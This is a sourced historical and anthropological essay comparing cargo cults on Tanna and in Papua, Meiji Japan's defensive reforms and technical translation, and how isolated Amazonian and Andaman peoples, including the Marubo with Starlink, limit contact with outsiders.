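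The best evidence for a motive of this kind comes from J. Kalsakau, a medical practitioner from Fila, an island near Port Vila, who told the government in 1949 that John Frum was "simply a strike for EDUCATION". He recalled that in about 1931 two young men on Fila had tried to leave the Presbyterian mission for the Adventists because it taught only the Bible. The British then sent some islanders to school in Fiji, and the discontent ended. Kalsakau was one of them, so he may have overrated the importance of schooling. But the leaders on Tanna did promise a school, along with goods, salaries, health and the departure of the whites.

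These explanations are mostly compatible. People understood the source of wealth through their local religion, and colonial rule gave them a reason to want a different order. The prophets were trying to make sense of foreign technology, but the technology alone seems unlikely to have produced the movements. The Siane, who had foreign goods before foreign rule, used them mainly for marriages and feasts. None of the theories explains the local pattern very well. On the Gulf of Papua, the village of Arihave was a centre of the movement, while Orokolo, a mile away, resisted it, and Williams didn't find out why.

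### A settler's label

The phrase "cargo cult" first appeared in print in November 1945, in the colonial magazine *Pacific Islands Monthly*. Norris Mervyn Bird, a long-time resident of New Guinea, was writing to warn readers about unrest, and he blamed missionaries for teaching people that they were equal. Anthropologists soon took up the term and applied it to earlier movements, including the one on the Vailala.

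Martha Kaplan objects to the whole category of "cargo cults". She studied the Tuka movement in Fiji, which Worsley had included in his book, and called it "neither cargo nor cult". In her view, colonial officials made "Tuka" into a single thing by naming it, outlawing it and deporting people for it. Something similar happened on Tanna, where the government began prosecuting people for "spreading false rumours".

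Lindstrom (1993) argues in *Cargo Cult* that outsiders enjoy cargo cult stories because the stories are really about Western desire. In his view, people in consumer societies always want more than they have, so they recognise themselves in tales of islanders who long for ships that never come. For example, when the naturalist David Attenborough visited Tanna in 1959 to film a "mysterious cargo cult", he pressed Nampas, one of the leaders, to say what cargo he wanted, suggesting refrigerators, trucks or aeroplanes. Nampas looked perplexed and avoided the question.

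These criticisms are strongest against the idea that all the movements were basically about goods, but they don't show that outsiders invented the cargo. Villagers on the Gulf of Papua were expecting a steamer full of axes and calico 26 years before Bird wrote his article, and the people on Ambrym who sat up at night were watching for a real ship. Some anthropologists still defend the term "cargo cult" as useful for comparison, but most have given it up, and leaders on Tanna reject it.

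### Feynman's runway

Many people know of cargo cults only from the physicist Richard Feynman. In a 1974 speech at the California Institute of Technology, he described South Sea islanders who had seen planes land with goods during the Second World War and wanted the planes to return. They made runways, lit fires along the sides and put a man in a hut with wooden headphones and bamboo antennas. Everything looked right, but no planes landed. Feynman used "cargo cult science" to mean research that looks scientific but lacks the honesty that makes science work.

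Feynman's picture is a good warning to scientists but a poor account of Tanna. The movement there was at least a year old when the Americans arrived. Neloiag's followers cleared their airfield in the middle of the war, while American planes were flying from bases elsewhere in the islands. Later followers made imitation radio antennas and still marched with bamboo rifles every 15 February, but by then this was a ceremony, rather like a military parade. Feynman's picture is closer to the flagpoles on the Gulf of Papua and the boys on Ambrym who tried to telephone the god of the volcano with vines and empty food tins.

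The metaphor also makes the copying seem more foolish than it was. On Henrich and Gil-White's theory, sensible learners everywhere do much the same.

### Tanna today

The John Frum movement has become a church and a political party, and has sent several members to parliament. *John Frum Movement Timeline*, a profile from August 2022, reports that most supporters no longer expect planes or ships. Enthusiasm for America has also faded, partly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The movement split into three in 2000, after a prophet called Fred Nase drew away many of its followers. Christian pastors and John Frum leaders asked the government to act against Nase, and in 2003 the state militia burned down his village. Isaac Wan, who led one of the other factions, died in November 2021, and his sons took over.

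Another movement on Tanna regards Prince Philip, the husband of Queen Elizabeth II, as the son of a volcano god. Facts and Details' *Cargo Cults* lists it as still active, but that page is an undated compilation, so it is poor evidence of what his followers have believed since he died in April 2021.

Followers of John Frum now mostly say that he came to save *kastom*, the island's traditional way of life, including kava, dancing and respect for ancestors. Most Christians on Tanna agree that he helped to preserve it. The dances at Sulphur Bay also attract tourists, who bring the villagers a useful income.

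## Japan, 1853–1890: copying the West to stay independent

Japan's rulers kept control of their country and sent officials abroad to inspect factories, whereas the people of Tanna met foreign goods under foreign rule and few of them could see where the goods were made. In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy brought four warships into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open relations with his country. By 1890 Japan had a conscript army, compulsory schools, railways and a written constitution, and no Western power had colonised it.

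Japan's leaders followed a strategy of defensive reform, which means adopting a stronger power's methods and institutions to stay independent of it. Many hoped to adopt Western techniques without Western values, so Japan is a good test of whether a society can do that.

### What the shogunate knew before Perry

The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, had governed from Edo since the early 1600s, while the emperor lived in Kyoto with almost no power. The shoguns allowed no Europeans except the Dutch to trade, and kept them to a small island at Nagasaki. In return, the Dutch had reported on world events since 1641, and from 1840 they added a special report on the Opium War, in which Britain was defeating China. According to the University of Tokyo's *Tell us of the Opium War* (2013), the Japanese interpreters struggled with words that were new to them, such as "treaty" and "colony".

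Japan softened its policy toward foreign ships in 1842, eleven years before Perry came. Since 1825, coastal officials had been under orders to drive these ships away by force. In July 1842, the head of the Dutch trading post warned that Britain planned to send ships to Japan once the war in China ended. Less than six weeks later, the shogunate told its officials to give passing ships firewood and water instead. Matsukata (2011), in *King Willem II's 1844 Letter to the Shogun*, thinks the shogunate wanted to avoid a war with Britain, though little is known about how it reached the decision.

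In 1844 the Dutch king wrote to the shogun about steamships and China's defeat, and advised him to "soften your laws against foreigners". Matsukata argues that the Dutch mainly wanted to find out whether Japan meant to open its ports, because they hoped to keep its Western trade for themselves. The magistrate at Nagasaki seems to have suspected this too, since a letter attributed to him calls the Dutch "sly". The shogunate replied in 1845 that its "ancestral laws" forbade it even to answer, because Holland was a country for trade and not for diplomacy. According to Matsukata, these laws were less ancient than they sounded, because officials were still turning past practice into a fixed ancestral law when they wrote the reply.

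The Dutch reports included rumours that Perry was coming. Senior officials saw him as a dangerous barbarian whose ships they could not fight, and nothing suggests they thought he might be a god.

### From "expel the barbarians" to buying their guns

Perry returned in 1854 and obtained a treaty that opened two ports to American ships. In 1858 the shogunate signed trade treaties with five Western powers. These limited the duties Japan could charge on imports and required foreigners accused of crimes in Japan to be tried in their own consuls' courts. Japan received no such rights abroad, and people came to call the 1858 agreements the unequal treaties.

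Many samurai, the hereditary warrior class, were furious. Their slogan was "Revere the emperor, expel the barbarians", and in 1860 a group of them killed the minister who had approved the trade treaties without the emperor's consent. Anyone who studied the West was at risk. In 1864, anti-foreign samurai killed Sakuma Shozan, a scholar who had summed up his plan for dealing with the West as "Eastern morality, Western technology". Fukuzawa Yukichi, a poor samurai's son who became the country's most widely read writer on the West, stayed indoors after dark for fifteen years.

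Two powerful domains in the south-west, Satsuma and Choshu, tested the slogan. Satsuma samurai killed an English merchant in 1862, and the next year British warships bombarded Kagoshima, the domain's capital, and burned much of it. Choshu fired on foreign ships in the Shimonoseki strait in 1863, and in 1864 a fleet from four Western countries destroyed the domain's guns. Itō Hirobumi, a young Choshu samurai studying in London, had hurried home with a friend to argue against the fight, but he failed to persuade the domain's leaders.

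After these defeats, both domains bought Western ships and rifles and made friends with the British. The bombardments showed that no single domain could expel the foreigners, and they probably did more than any argument to persuade samurai that Japan needed one government and one army.

But interest in Western machinery predated the defeats. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) recounts how a lord of Satsuma came across an English book on cotton spinning in the 1850s. Nobody around him could read it, so he sent it to Nagasaki for translation into Dutch, which took a year. The resulting mill opened in 1867. Satsuma was therefore planning a cotton mill while many of its samurai wanted to drive out foreigners. They saw no contradiction, since they wanted the machines partly to help them resist the West.

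Satsuma and Choshu allied in 1866 and overthrew the shogunate in January 1868, in the name of the fifteen-year-old emperor Meiji. They had condemned the shogunate for giving in to foreigners, yet within weeks the new government promised to honour the treaties.

### Samurai abolish the samurai

In April 1868 the emperor swore the Charter Oath, a statement of aims in five articles. In the translation in the University of Texas' *Charter Oath of 1868*, it promised that "evil customs of the past shall be broken off" and that the government would seek knowledge throughout the world "so as to strengthen the foundations of imperial rule". Public notices posted the next day told ordinary people to be loyal and, despite the government's interest in foreign knowledge, banned Christianity as an evil religion.

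In 1871 the government replaced the roughly 300 domains with fewer prefectures, run by its own officials. The lords received generous incomes and no longer had to worry about their domains' debts, which helps explain why they didn't fight. Conscription began in 1873, and commoners now did the military work that had justified the samurai's privileges. In 1876 the government banned most samurai from wearing swords in public and replaced their stipends with bonds that paid much less.

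Like Hawaii's chiefs in 1819, these rulers were dismantling the order that had given them their rank. They had less to lose than the great lords. Most were middle- and lower-ranking samurai, whose stipends were often too small to live on, and they had risen to power through ability and war. The government also needed the money, because stipends took up around a third of its revenue.

Western learning also weakened rank without anyone having to plan it. Willamette University's *The Charter Oath* quotes the historian Thomas Smith, who observed that a samurai family could not teach its children calculus or commercial law at home. Children had to learn these subjects at school, and the schools were open to everyone, so for a generation or two Japanese of all classes were, in Smith's words, "born cultural equals". The old men of the Yir Yoront had lost authority in much the same way. Smith's phrase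 is too strong, though, because a poor farmer's son might sit in the same elementary classroom as a former samurai's son, but his family could seldom afford the years of schooling that led to a good post.

Elementary school became compulsory in 1872. Parents lost a child's labour and at first had to pay fees, and in an 1877 report the education ministry admitted that people did not yet see schooling as useful. Attendance rose from about 40 per cent of boys and 15 per cent of girls in 1874 to 58 and 23 per cent by 1879. Private schools for commoners had already been plentiful before 1868, according to the Center for History and New Media's *Primary Sources by Region*.

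The government also sent officials to study the West directly. In December 1871 about a hundred officials and students left for the United States and Europe under Iwakura Tomomi, a court noble, and the main party was away for nearly two years. The Iwakura Mission failed to get the treaties revised. Its members visited factories, schools and parliaments, and came home convinced that Japan had to reform before it could challenge other countries.

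Meanwhile, the Japanese government hired about 2,400 foreign experts as teachers and advisers, and in 1876 their pay took up about 2 per cent of its budget. A purchasing agent for the shogunate had already explained the reasoning, saying that Japan should buy "a live machine", meaning an instructor, along with the dead one.

### Learning to spin cotton from a book

Juhász and colleagues argue that translation mattered even more than the foreign experts. Perry's men demonstrated a working locomotive and a telegraph in 1854, but seeing the machines did not give people the vocabulary to explain them to each other. The Japanese language gained about 100 new words a year both before and after the demonstration, until the 1860s. The number then rose to about 500 a year, when a government office called the Institute of Barbarian Books produced an English–Japanese dictionary, and it passed 1,000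 a year after a much larger dictionary appeared in 1871.

Translators needed agreed Japanese terms before they could write useful manuals. They built many of these from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. Fukuzawa, for example, made *denshin*, "telegraph", from the characters for "electric" and "message". Japanese translators had translated only eight Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, but the total reached 608 by 1900. Of the translators whom the economists could identify from the 1870s and early 1880s, 74 per cent worked for the government. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations because rivals could paraphrase them.

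To test whether the books affected industry, Juhász and colleagues collected 460 technical manuals in English, on subjects from cotton to perfume. They compared the wording of each industry's manuals with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852, using cosine similarity, a measure based on weighted word frequencies. It is 0 if two texts share no vocabulary and 1 if they use words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest at 0.146, while lead scored 0.007. A high score meant that the Industrial Revolution had produced a lot of written knowledge that the industry could use.

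They then compared the scores with the growth of exports between about 1880 and 1910. In Japan, exports from an industry that scored one standard deviation higher grew about 12 percentage points a year faster. In places where most people spoke English, French, German or Italian, the languages of 84 per cent of the world's technical books in 1870, exports from such an industry grew less than one point faster. Elsewhere they grew about seven points slower.

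Between 1875 and 1880, Japan's high-scoring industries grew more slowly than the others, as they did in much of Asia. The number of technical books in Japanese quadrupled in the 1880s, from 706 to 2,823, and by 1895 the high-scoring industries were clearly growing faster. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883 and around 60 per cent by 1896.

This is good evidence that translation helped, but weaker evidence for the economists' larger claim that technical books in the local language may have been necessary for industrialization. The score accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in growth among Japanese industries. The first children in the compulsory schools also reached working age in the early 1880s, just when exports took off. Juhász and colleagues answer that literacy rose gradually while exports changed suddenly, and that other reforms,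 such as banks and railways, had modest results in other poor countries. But the reforms may have worked together, and it is hard to tell from one country's history what would have happened without one of them.

The manuals suggest that people could learn a good deal of technique without adopting Western values. A mill manager who read a translated catalogue from an English machine maker did not have to learn English or talk to a missionary. But the translators also introduced Western ideas about economics and society. Kanda Takahira translated a book on economics in the 1860s and took from it the idea of a new land tax, which later paid for much of the reform programme. Fukuzawa, who had found a word for "telegraph", also popularised *bunmei* as the Japanese word for "civilization".

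### Fukuzawa and the spirit of civilization

Fukuzawa travelled to the United States and Europe as a translator in the 1860s, and founded the school that became Keio University. Each pamphlet in his series *An Encouragement of Learning* sold about 200,000 copies. In *An Outline of a Theory of Civilization* (1875), he argued that Japan had been borrowing in the wrong order. Seifert (2021), in *A Perspective for Japan*, quotes him asking whether a man was enlightened "just because he eats meat", which few Japanese then did. Fukuzawa saw clothes, buildings and even laws as outward forms that a country could copy or buy. He wanted Japan to change the spirit of the people first, which was harder, and then its laws and material things.

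This is nearly the reverse of Sakuma's slogan, and Fukuzawa's reason was practical. In the historian John Dower's summary (quoted in Liberty Fund, 2022), Fukuzawa argued that Western strength rested on science, which required a spirit of free inquiry among ordinary people, so a country that wanted that strength needed liberal values too.

Japan built universities and laboratories under a government that censored newspapers. According to the encyclopedia article *Japanese Scientific Thought*, Western science did not set off the clash of values one might expect. The central government created the scientific profession by decree, and new scientists only had to master the views that were standard abroad. Older Japanese ideas about nature were of no use in such a career, so they lost their place in science without anyone having to refute them.

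Fukuzawa's liberalism also had limits. Celarent (2014), in *An Outline of a Theory of Civilization by Fukuzawa Yukichi*, argues that Fukuzawa's real subject was national strength. The last chapter of Fukuzawa's book puts the survival of Japan and its people first and leaves civilization for later. Someone who values liberty because it makes the country strong has a reason to give it up if something else seems to work better. Seifert is more sympathetic and finds in the same book a more democratic plan than the one the government followed. The text supports both readings, since Fukuzawa praised free debate but also compared the ignorant majority to sheep.

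Others had wanted only Western techniques and were dismayed by the customs that came with them. Torio Koyata, a senior army officer, had worked to modernise the army so that Japan could resist foreign threats. He complained that afterwards "suddenly everything had to be in the Western manner". His complaint shows how quickly Western fashions spread beyond the army, but most Japanese lived in villages, where few people had a Western haircut or a chance to eat beef.

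### Christianity stays out, but rights get in

Western governments objected to the ban on Christianity, and in 1873 Japan took down the notices that announced it. Missionaries opened schools and won some influential converts. But Christians have remained around one per cent of the population, so Toynbee was wrong to say "unavoidably", at least about religion.

Some Japanese used Western ideas to keep Christianity out. Shimaji Mokurai, a Buddhist priest, visited Europe in 1872 and 1873 and learned about the quarrels there between science and the churches. Krämer (2025) describes how he drew on these quarrels to attack belief in a creator god as irrational.

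Political ideas were harder to exclude. In the mid-1870s, members of the public attended reading circles where people from Fukuzawa's school read John Stuart Mill and Alexis de Tocqueville (Keio University, 2025). In January 1874 Itagaki Taisuke, a former minister, and several colleagues petitioned for an elected assembly. Campaigners could quote the government's Charter Oath, which had promised "deliberative assemblies", although this had probably meant councils of lords and samurai.

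The first leaders of the popular rights movement were samurai who had left the government after losing an argument over whether to invade Korea, so they had personal reasons to want a share of power. But within a few years the movement had spread well beyond them. In 1881 a schoolteacher and a group of villagers in the hills west of Tokyo drafted a constitution of 204 articles, with a long list of rights. It lay in a family storehouse until a historian found it in 1968. The government restricted public meetings and the press, but in October 1881 it promised a parliament by 1890.

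Saigō Takamori, another leader who resigned over Korea, went home to Satsuma and set up military schools. In 1877 he led tens of thousands of former samurai in a rebellion, which the new conscript army took about seven months to defeat. The fighting began after some of his men seized ammunition from a government arsenal. The rebels used rifles and artillery, although popular accounts present Saigō as a defender of the sword against the gun. They were much angrier about losing their stipends and standing than about Western machines. After 1877 nobody tried again to restore the samurai by force.

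### New traditions

Itō Hirobumi went to Berlin and Vienna for advice on the promised constitution. In 1888 he told the emperor's advisers that constitutional government in Europe rested on a long history and on religion, which united people's hearts. He thought Japan's religions were too weak to do this, so the imperial house would have to do it instead. Itō evidently believed that a Western institution needed some shared belief to support it, and he looked for a Japanese one.

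The constitution of 1889 set up a largely Prussian system of government, but it was presented as a gift from the emperor, whose family was said to descend from the gods. He gave it to his subjects on 11 February, the supposed anniversary of the founding of the dynasty in 660 BC. The constitution called him "sacred and inviolable". It granted rights within limits set by law and created an elected lower house, for which only about one per cent of the population could vote.

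The schools went through a similar change. In 1879 Motoda Nagazane, the emperor's Confucian tutor, toured provincial schools with him and was alarmed by what they taught. According to the Center for History and New Media's *Imperial Rescript*, he then drafted a statement defining Japanese tradition as essentially Confucian. Itō and others resisted, and the Imperial Rescript on Education of 1890 was a compromise. Pupils had to memorise the rescript, which told them in recognisably Confucian language to be filial to their parents and affectionate to their brothers and sisters.

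The rescript also told the emperor's subjects to "offer yourselves courageously to the State". The commentary in the Center for History and New Media's *The Imperial Rescript on Education* describes this as the outlook of a modern nation state, which expects every member to make sacrifices for the whole. Under the shoguns, a farmer owed his lord taxes and obedience, but nobody had asked him to identify with Japan. Schoolchildren now recited the text kneeling before a picture of the emperor. The official portrait sent to schools was a photograph of an Italian artist's drawing, which showed the emperor in a Western-style uniform.

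Other supposedly ancient customs were also partly new. Most Japanese had worshipped Buddhas and local gods together for centuries, until the government ordered the two forms of worship to be separated in 1868 and promoted Shinto, the worship of the gods, to support the throne. Crowds in many places then wrecked Buddhist temples. Bushidō, the "way of the warrior", became a popular national ethic mainly in the 1890s and 1900s, when the warrior class no longer existed. Inoue Tetsujirō, a philosopher who had spent six years in Germany, was one of its chief promoters and also wrote a well-known commentary on the Rescript.

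The government kept some Western values out by changing Japanese ones. Filial piety and reverence for the emperor were old, but the government selected them, spread them through Western-style schools and attached them to a new duty to the nation. The slogan "Japanese spirit, Western technique" is therefore a poor description of what happened.

### Why China's reforms went differently

Qing China tried a similar strategy. From 1861, after two wars with Britain, provincial leaders such as Li Hongzhang built arsenals, shipyards and a modern fleet in the self-strengthening movement. Its supporters wanted Chinese learning as the foundation and Western learning for practical use, which was close to Sakuma's idea. The Shanghai arsenal had a translation office, and Japanese reformers read Western books in Chinese translation. But China left its main institutions alone. Until 1905, men rose to high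 office by passing examinations on the Confucian classics, so an ambitious family had little reason to make its son an engineer. Japan abolished its domains and stipends, and used the taxes it could then collect to pay for schools. Juhász and colleagues estimate that by 1884 Japan raised eight times as much tax per person as China. When the two countries went to war over Korea in 1894, Japan won within nine months.

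China probably fell behind Japan more because its government lacked money and central control than because it wanted Western tools without giving up Confucian values, especially since Japan's government was promoting Confucian morals again by 1890. The Qing were recovering from the Taiping civil war, which had killed at least twenty million people, and they governed a population about ten times Japan's. They had fought that war with armies raised by provincial leaders, who kept much of the money and power afterwards. Japan also had the advantage of watching China lose first. Chinese industry still had some success. By 1910 China's modern spinning mills got 79 per cent as much output from their capital as Britain's did, compared with 96 per cent for Japan's.

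### Who paid, at home and abroad

Farmers paid for most of the reforms. The land tax of 1873 was 3 per cent of the land's assessed value, payable in cash, and unlike the old rice tax it did not fall when the harvest was bad. Protests persuaded the government to cut it to 2.5 per cent in 1877. In the early 1880s the government reduced the money supply to stop inflation. Rice prices fell, and many farmers lost their land. Thousands of people in the Chichibu district rose against their creditors and the authorities in 1884, and troops put them down.

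Conscription also caused riots. The official announcement had called military service a "blood tax", and some villagers thought the government meant to take their blood. In 1873 rioters in western Japan burned schools and killed people from former outcaste communities. The government had declared these communities equal to other commoners two years earlier, but their neighbours' attitudes towards them had not changed.

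Japan's neighbours suffered more. The Japanese government took over the lands of the Ainu, the Indigenous people of Hokkaido in the north, and in 1879 annexed the Ryukyu kingdom in the south. In 1874 it sent troops to Taiwan and made China pay an indemnity. "Leave Asia", an 1885 editorial in Fukuzawa's newspaper, argued that Japan should not wait for China and Korea to reform and should treat them as Westerners did. Japan took Taiwan after defeating China in 1895, and annexed Korea in 1910.

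Japanese armies had invaded Korea in the 1590s, so the idea of conquest did not come from the West. But the methods were familiar from Perry and the treaties, and so was the justification that a civilized country had rights over less civilized ones. Celarent warns against blaming Fukuzawa for everything that followed, and points out that the European liberals he had read came from countries with their own empires.

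Defensive reform achieved its own aim. Japan stayed independent and persuaded the Western powers to give up their consular courts in 1899. It had forced Korea to accept Japanese consular courts in 1876, after sending warships there.

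## Peoples who limit contact: North Sentinel, Brazil and the Marubo

Some small peoples have tried to keep foreigners away, or to accept a foreign technology and control how they use it. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal, drive off nearly everyone who lands. Brazil's government has aimed since 1987 to leave isolated peoples alone unless they are in danger or seek contact. The Marubo, in the far west of the Brazilian Amazon, asked for satellite internet and then decided when to switch it off.

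### North Sentinel

North Sentinel is a small, forested island ringed by reefs, one of India's Andaman Islands. No outsider speaks its people's language, and nobody knows whether the islanders number fifty or several hundred. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took an elderly couple and four children to the colonial town of Port Blair. They fell ill and the couple died, so Portman sent the children back with presents. No one has been able to ask the islanders why they are hostile to outsiders, but this may be the reason.

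Indian anthropologists began leaving gifts on North Sentinel's beaches in 1967, and in 1991 some islanders waded out and took coconuts from the anthropologists' hands. India ended these trips later in the 1990s. A 1956 regulation protecting the Andaman peoples bars anyone from landing on the island or entering the waters around it without permission.

In November 2018 John Allen Chau, an American missionary, paid fishermen to smuggle him to North Sentinel Island, where the islanders killed him. The police arrested the fishermen but left Chau's body on the island. In March 2025 they arrested another American, who had landed briefly and left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut on the beach. Both men got past the patrols, so the islanders' reputation probably deters more visitors than the coastguard does.

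The Sentinelese make arrowheads from iron they take from ships wrecked on the reefs. The Siane of New Guinea also got metal before they met the people who made it, but the Sentinelese seem to want to keep avoiding those people. Outsiders can only watch what the Sentinelese do, and don't know which customs the Sentinelese think they are protecting.

### Why Brazil stopped seeking contact

For most of the twentieth century, Brazil sent frontiersmen called *sertanistas* to find isolated peoples and win them over with gifts such as steel axes and machetes. Sydney Possuelo did this work in the 1970s and 1980s for FUNAI, the federal agency for Indigenous peoples. The aim was to move people off their land and into settlements, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Is Brazil Prepared for a 'Decade of Contacts' with Emerging Tribes?* (2015). The land was often wanted for roads and other projects.

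The *sertanistas* saw many people die after contact because they had no immunity to outsiders' diseases. In some groups, between 50 and 90 per cent died. Possuelo recalled that the flu virus "was like a suicide bomber". In June 1987 he organised a meeting of contact specialists, who concluded that contact itself did harm. According to the Instituto Socioambiental, a Brazilian organisation that documents Indigenous peoples, they decided that FUNAI should contact only groups at risk, and no longer make contact just to clear the way for construction. FUNAI would also map the land of isolated peoples and keep loggers, miners and settlers out. Health care became part of the government's work with newly contacted peoples only after this change, according to *A «halfway» policy*.

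The officials in 1987 were relying on their own experience. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) later compiled records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The median epidemic struck a group of 180 people and killed 32 of them, or 18 per cent, within a year. The average death rate was 25 per cent, and the highest was 97 per cent. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three-quarters of the outbreaks.

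A single epidemic therefore did not usually kill half of a people. But epidemics returned about every seven years on average, and more often soon after contact. Three epidemics that each killed a quarter of the people would leave about 42 of every 100 alive, not counting births. The *sertanistas*' figures are therefore believable as total losses over several epidemics in the worst-hit groups.

### The Xinane come out of the forest

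Even when a government decides not to contact a group, the group may make contact itself. In June 2014 four young men from a group that FUNAI calls the Xinane walked into Simpatia, an Ashaninka village near the Peruvian border. They took machetes, metal pots and clothes while the villagers hid indoors. The four later told interpreters that non-Indigenous men had attacked their people in Peru, in an area that cocaine smugglers used. FUNAI had left its nearby base in 2011 after armed traffickers surrounded it.

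A FUNAI team met seven of the Xinane on 29 June. The next day some were coughing, and they soon went back into the forest, possibly taking the infection home to as many as 60 people. The first doctor, Douglas Rodrigues, did not reach the area until 6 July. He and his colleagues found the men, treated them and persuaded them to stay at the abandoned base until they recovered. Later that month 34 Xinane men, women and children came in for vaccinations.

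Nobody is known to have died, but Rodrigues thought the virus happened to be mild and that influenza might have killed many. In 2014 FUNAI received a fifth of the money it had requested for finding and protecting isolated groups. It had 15 of the 30 frontier posts it wanted and two of the 14 specialist field teams it needed.

### The argument over controlled contact

Walker and Hill (2015) argued in *Protecting isolated tribes*, an editorial in the journal *Science*, that governments should stop waiting for such accidents and plan contact instead. According to *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, from ASU News at Hill's university, they reasoned that loggers, miners and smugglers will eventually reach every isolated group, so leaving people alone only means that these will be the first outsiders they meet. Governments should instead send doctors and interpreters who can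 stay for at least a year, with enough food. Kim Hill, who had worked with recently contacted peoples for nearly thirty years, added that people who had come out of isolation often said they had stayed hidden because they feared death or slavery. If so, isolation is less of a free choice than it appears.

The study of epidemics gives this some support. Walker and colleagues fitted a curve in which the death rate in an epidemic is 26 per cent at the time of peaceful contact and halves about every 19 years afterwards. Death rates also fell over the period as a whole, from an estimated 24 per cent for a contact in 1963 to 10 per cent for one in 2015. But each trend explained only about a fifth of the variation in death rates between epidemics, and the records include just four epidemics since 2000, two of them hepatitis, which seldom kills. The study also covered only contacts that led to epidemics,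 so it can't show how often a contact passes without one.

Hill's own cases are more persuasive, though they support both sides. In 1978, missionaries and anthropologists gave antibiotics and food to a band of 25 Ache in Paraguay, and only one person died. In another Ache group of 35, where a missionary family arrived in 1979 and stayed, nobody died of contact-related disease. But dozens of Yora in Peru died within weeks after missionaries who had cared for them for up to six months went on leave. Walker and colleagues conclude that a team must be ready to stay for years or even decades. The agency could hardly promise that, since it took a week to get a doctor to Simpatia.

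Ten Indigenous organisations from Brazil, Paraguay and Peru rejected the proposal for controlled contact in Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*. They called it "dangerous and illegal" and said that violence and land theft were the real threats. One signatory was an organisation of the Aché, the people Hill knew best. Peru's Indigenous federations called the idea "arrogant and irresponsible" in a statement quoted in Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*

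Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, overstates some of its claims. Its *A Dangerous Controversy* says outsiders' attempts at contact are "always fatal", but the second Ache case contradicts this. It also says that uncontacted peoples thrive where their lands are protected. That may be true on North Sentinel, but it is hard to check for people whom nobody can visit. The campaign's phrase "forced contact" is also disputable, since Walker and Hill did not propose using weapons. Still, a government that seeks out people who are hiding from it has not asked for their consent.

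The practical objections seem stronger. FUNAI's own specialists replied that "there is never absolute control in contact situations", even with a well-equipped team, as Brazzil reported. In *Isolated tribes*, a letter to *Science*, Feather (2015) pointed out that oil companies and loggers would welcome a policy of contact. Peru was supposed to be leaving the Yora alone, yet it had opened about a third of their reserve to gas extraction. Feather agreed with Walker and Hill that isolated peoples had little chance without far better protection. They disagreed about whether a government that failed to guard a boundary could be trusted to manage contact, and the record of 2014 seems to justify the doubts. The best parts of the controlled-contact plan, such as trained medical teams and stocks of vaccine, would be just as useful to a government that waited for people to come out on their own.

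### The Marubo ask for the internet

The Marubo, who number about 2,000, have not been isolated since the late nineteenth century, when rubber tappers reached them and brought decades of violence and disease. The Marubo later began using guns, chainsaws and boat motors. They live in the Javari Valley, a reserve the size of Portugal with no roads, where some villages take a week to reach.

In 2023 one of their leaders, Enoque Marubo, and a Brazilian activist, Flora Dutra, sent out a video asking for help buying antennas for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. (All Marubo use the same surname.) An American woman paid for twenty, and men carried them through the forest that September. Jack Nicas of *The New York Times* visited the following April, and the NZ Herald reprinted his report.

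Enoque told Nicas that the internet had at first disrupted daily life badly, because "if you don't hunt, fish and plant, you don't eat". The leaders limited it to two hours in the morning, five in the evening and all day on Sunday. This limit was fairly easy to enforce because villagers shared the antennas. The old men of the Yir Yoront had controlled stone axes in much the same way, until a mission gave everyone a steel one. Controlling what people watched was harder. One father deleted violent games from his sons' phones but suspected they had hidden others.

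Tsainama Marubo, 73, said young people had grown lazy, were "learning the ways of the white people" and cared less about making dyes and shell jewellery. Then she asked Nicas not to take the internet away. Two 15-year-old girls said they chatted with strangers on Instagram. One now dreamed of travelling the world, and the other wanted to be a dentist in São Paulo. TamaSay Marubo, the group's first female leader, thought some young people kept up the traditions while others wanted to spend all afternoon on their phones.

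Enoque most valued being able to call for help in emergencies. Someone bitten by a venomous snake may need a helicopter, and villages used to relay the request by amateur radio. Now they could call at once, which he said had already saved lives. Teachers also sent lessons between villages, and leaders reported damage to the forest.

The harshest critic was Alfredo Marubo, who led a rival association. He worried that the Marubo would lose their history because they pass it on by word of mouth. He also said that young men were sharing pornography in group chats, and that other leaders had told him of more aggressive sexual behaviour. That last claim had passed through at least two people before it reached Nicas, and it came from a political opponent of the man who had brought the antennas.

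Nicas said he spent a week with the Marubo, though according to a later lawsuit he was in the village for less than 48 hours. His report is good evidence of what people were arguing about, but he did not measure how much had changed. Nobody seems to have compared how long people spent hunting, or how many children learned the old stories, before and after the antennas came, and there is no count of the lives saved.

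The internet was also less new to the Marubo than the report suggested. The anthropologist Javier Ruedas, who visited several times between 1997 and 2009, explains in 404 Media's *'Remote' Amazonian Tribes Have Been Using the Internet for a Long Time* that many Marubo families have a second home in the town of Atalaia do Norte, where their children go to school and people have used social networks for years. Elders were already worried about pornography in 2009. Some of what Tsainama noticed may therefore have begun with schooling in town, although Starlink brought the internet into the villages.

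### A false story and a lawsuit

More than 100 websites turned Nicas's few lines about pornography into a story that the Marubo had become addicted to it. The celebrity site TMZ used the headline "Elon Musk's Starlink Hookup Leaves A Remote Tribe Addicted To Porn." About a week after his first report, Nicas wrote that the addiction claim was false and that he had seen no hint of it in the forest.

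The Marubo, Enoque and Dutra sued *The New York Times*, TMZ and Yahoo in Los Angeles in May 2025. They argued that the newspaper had portrayed the Marubo as "unable to handle basic exposure to the internet", according to the BBC's *Amazon tribe sues New York Times over story*. They wanted at least $180 million from each defendant.

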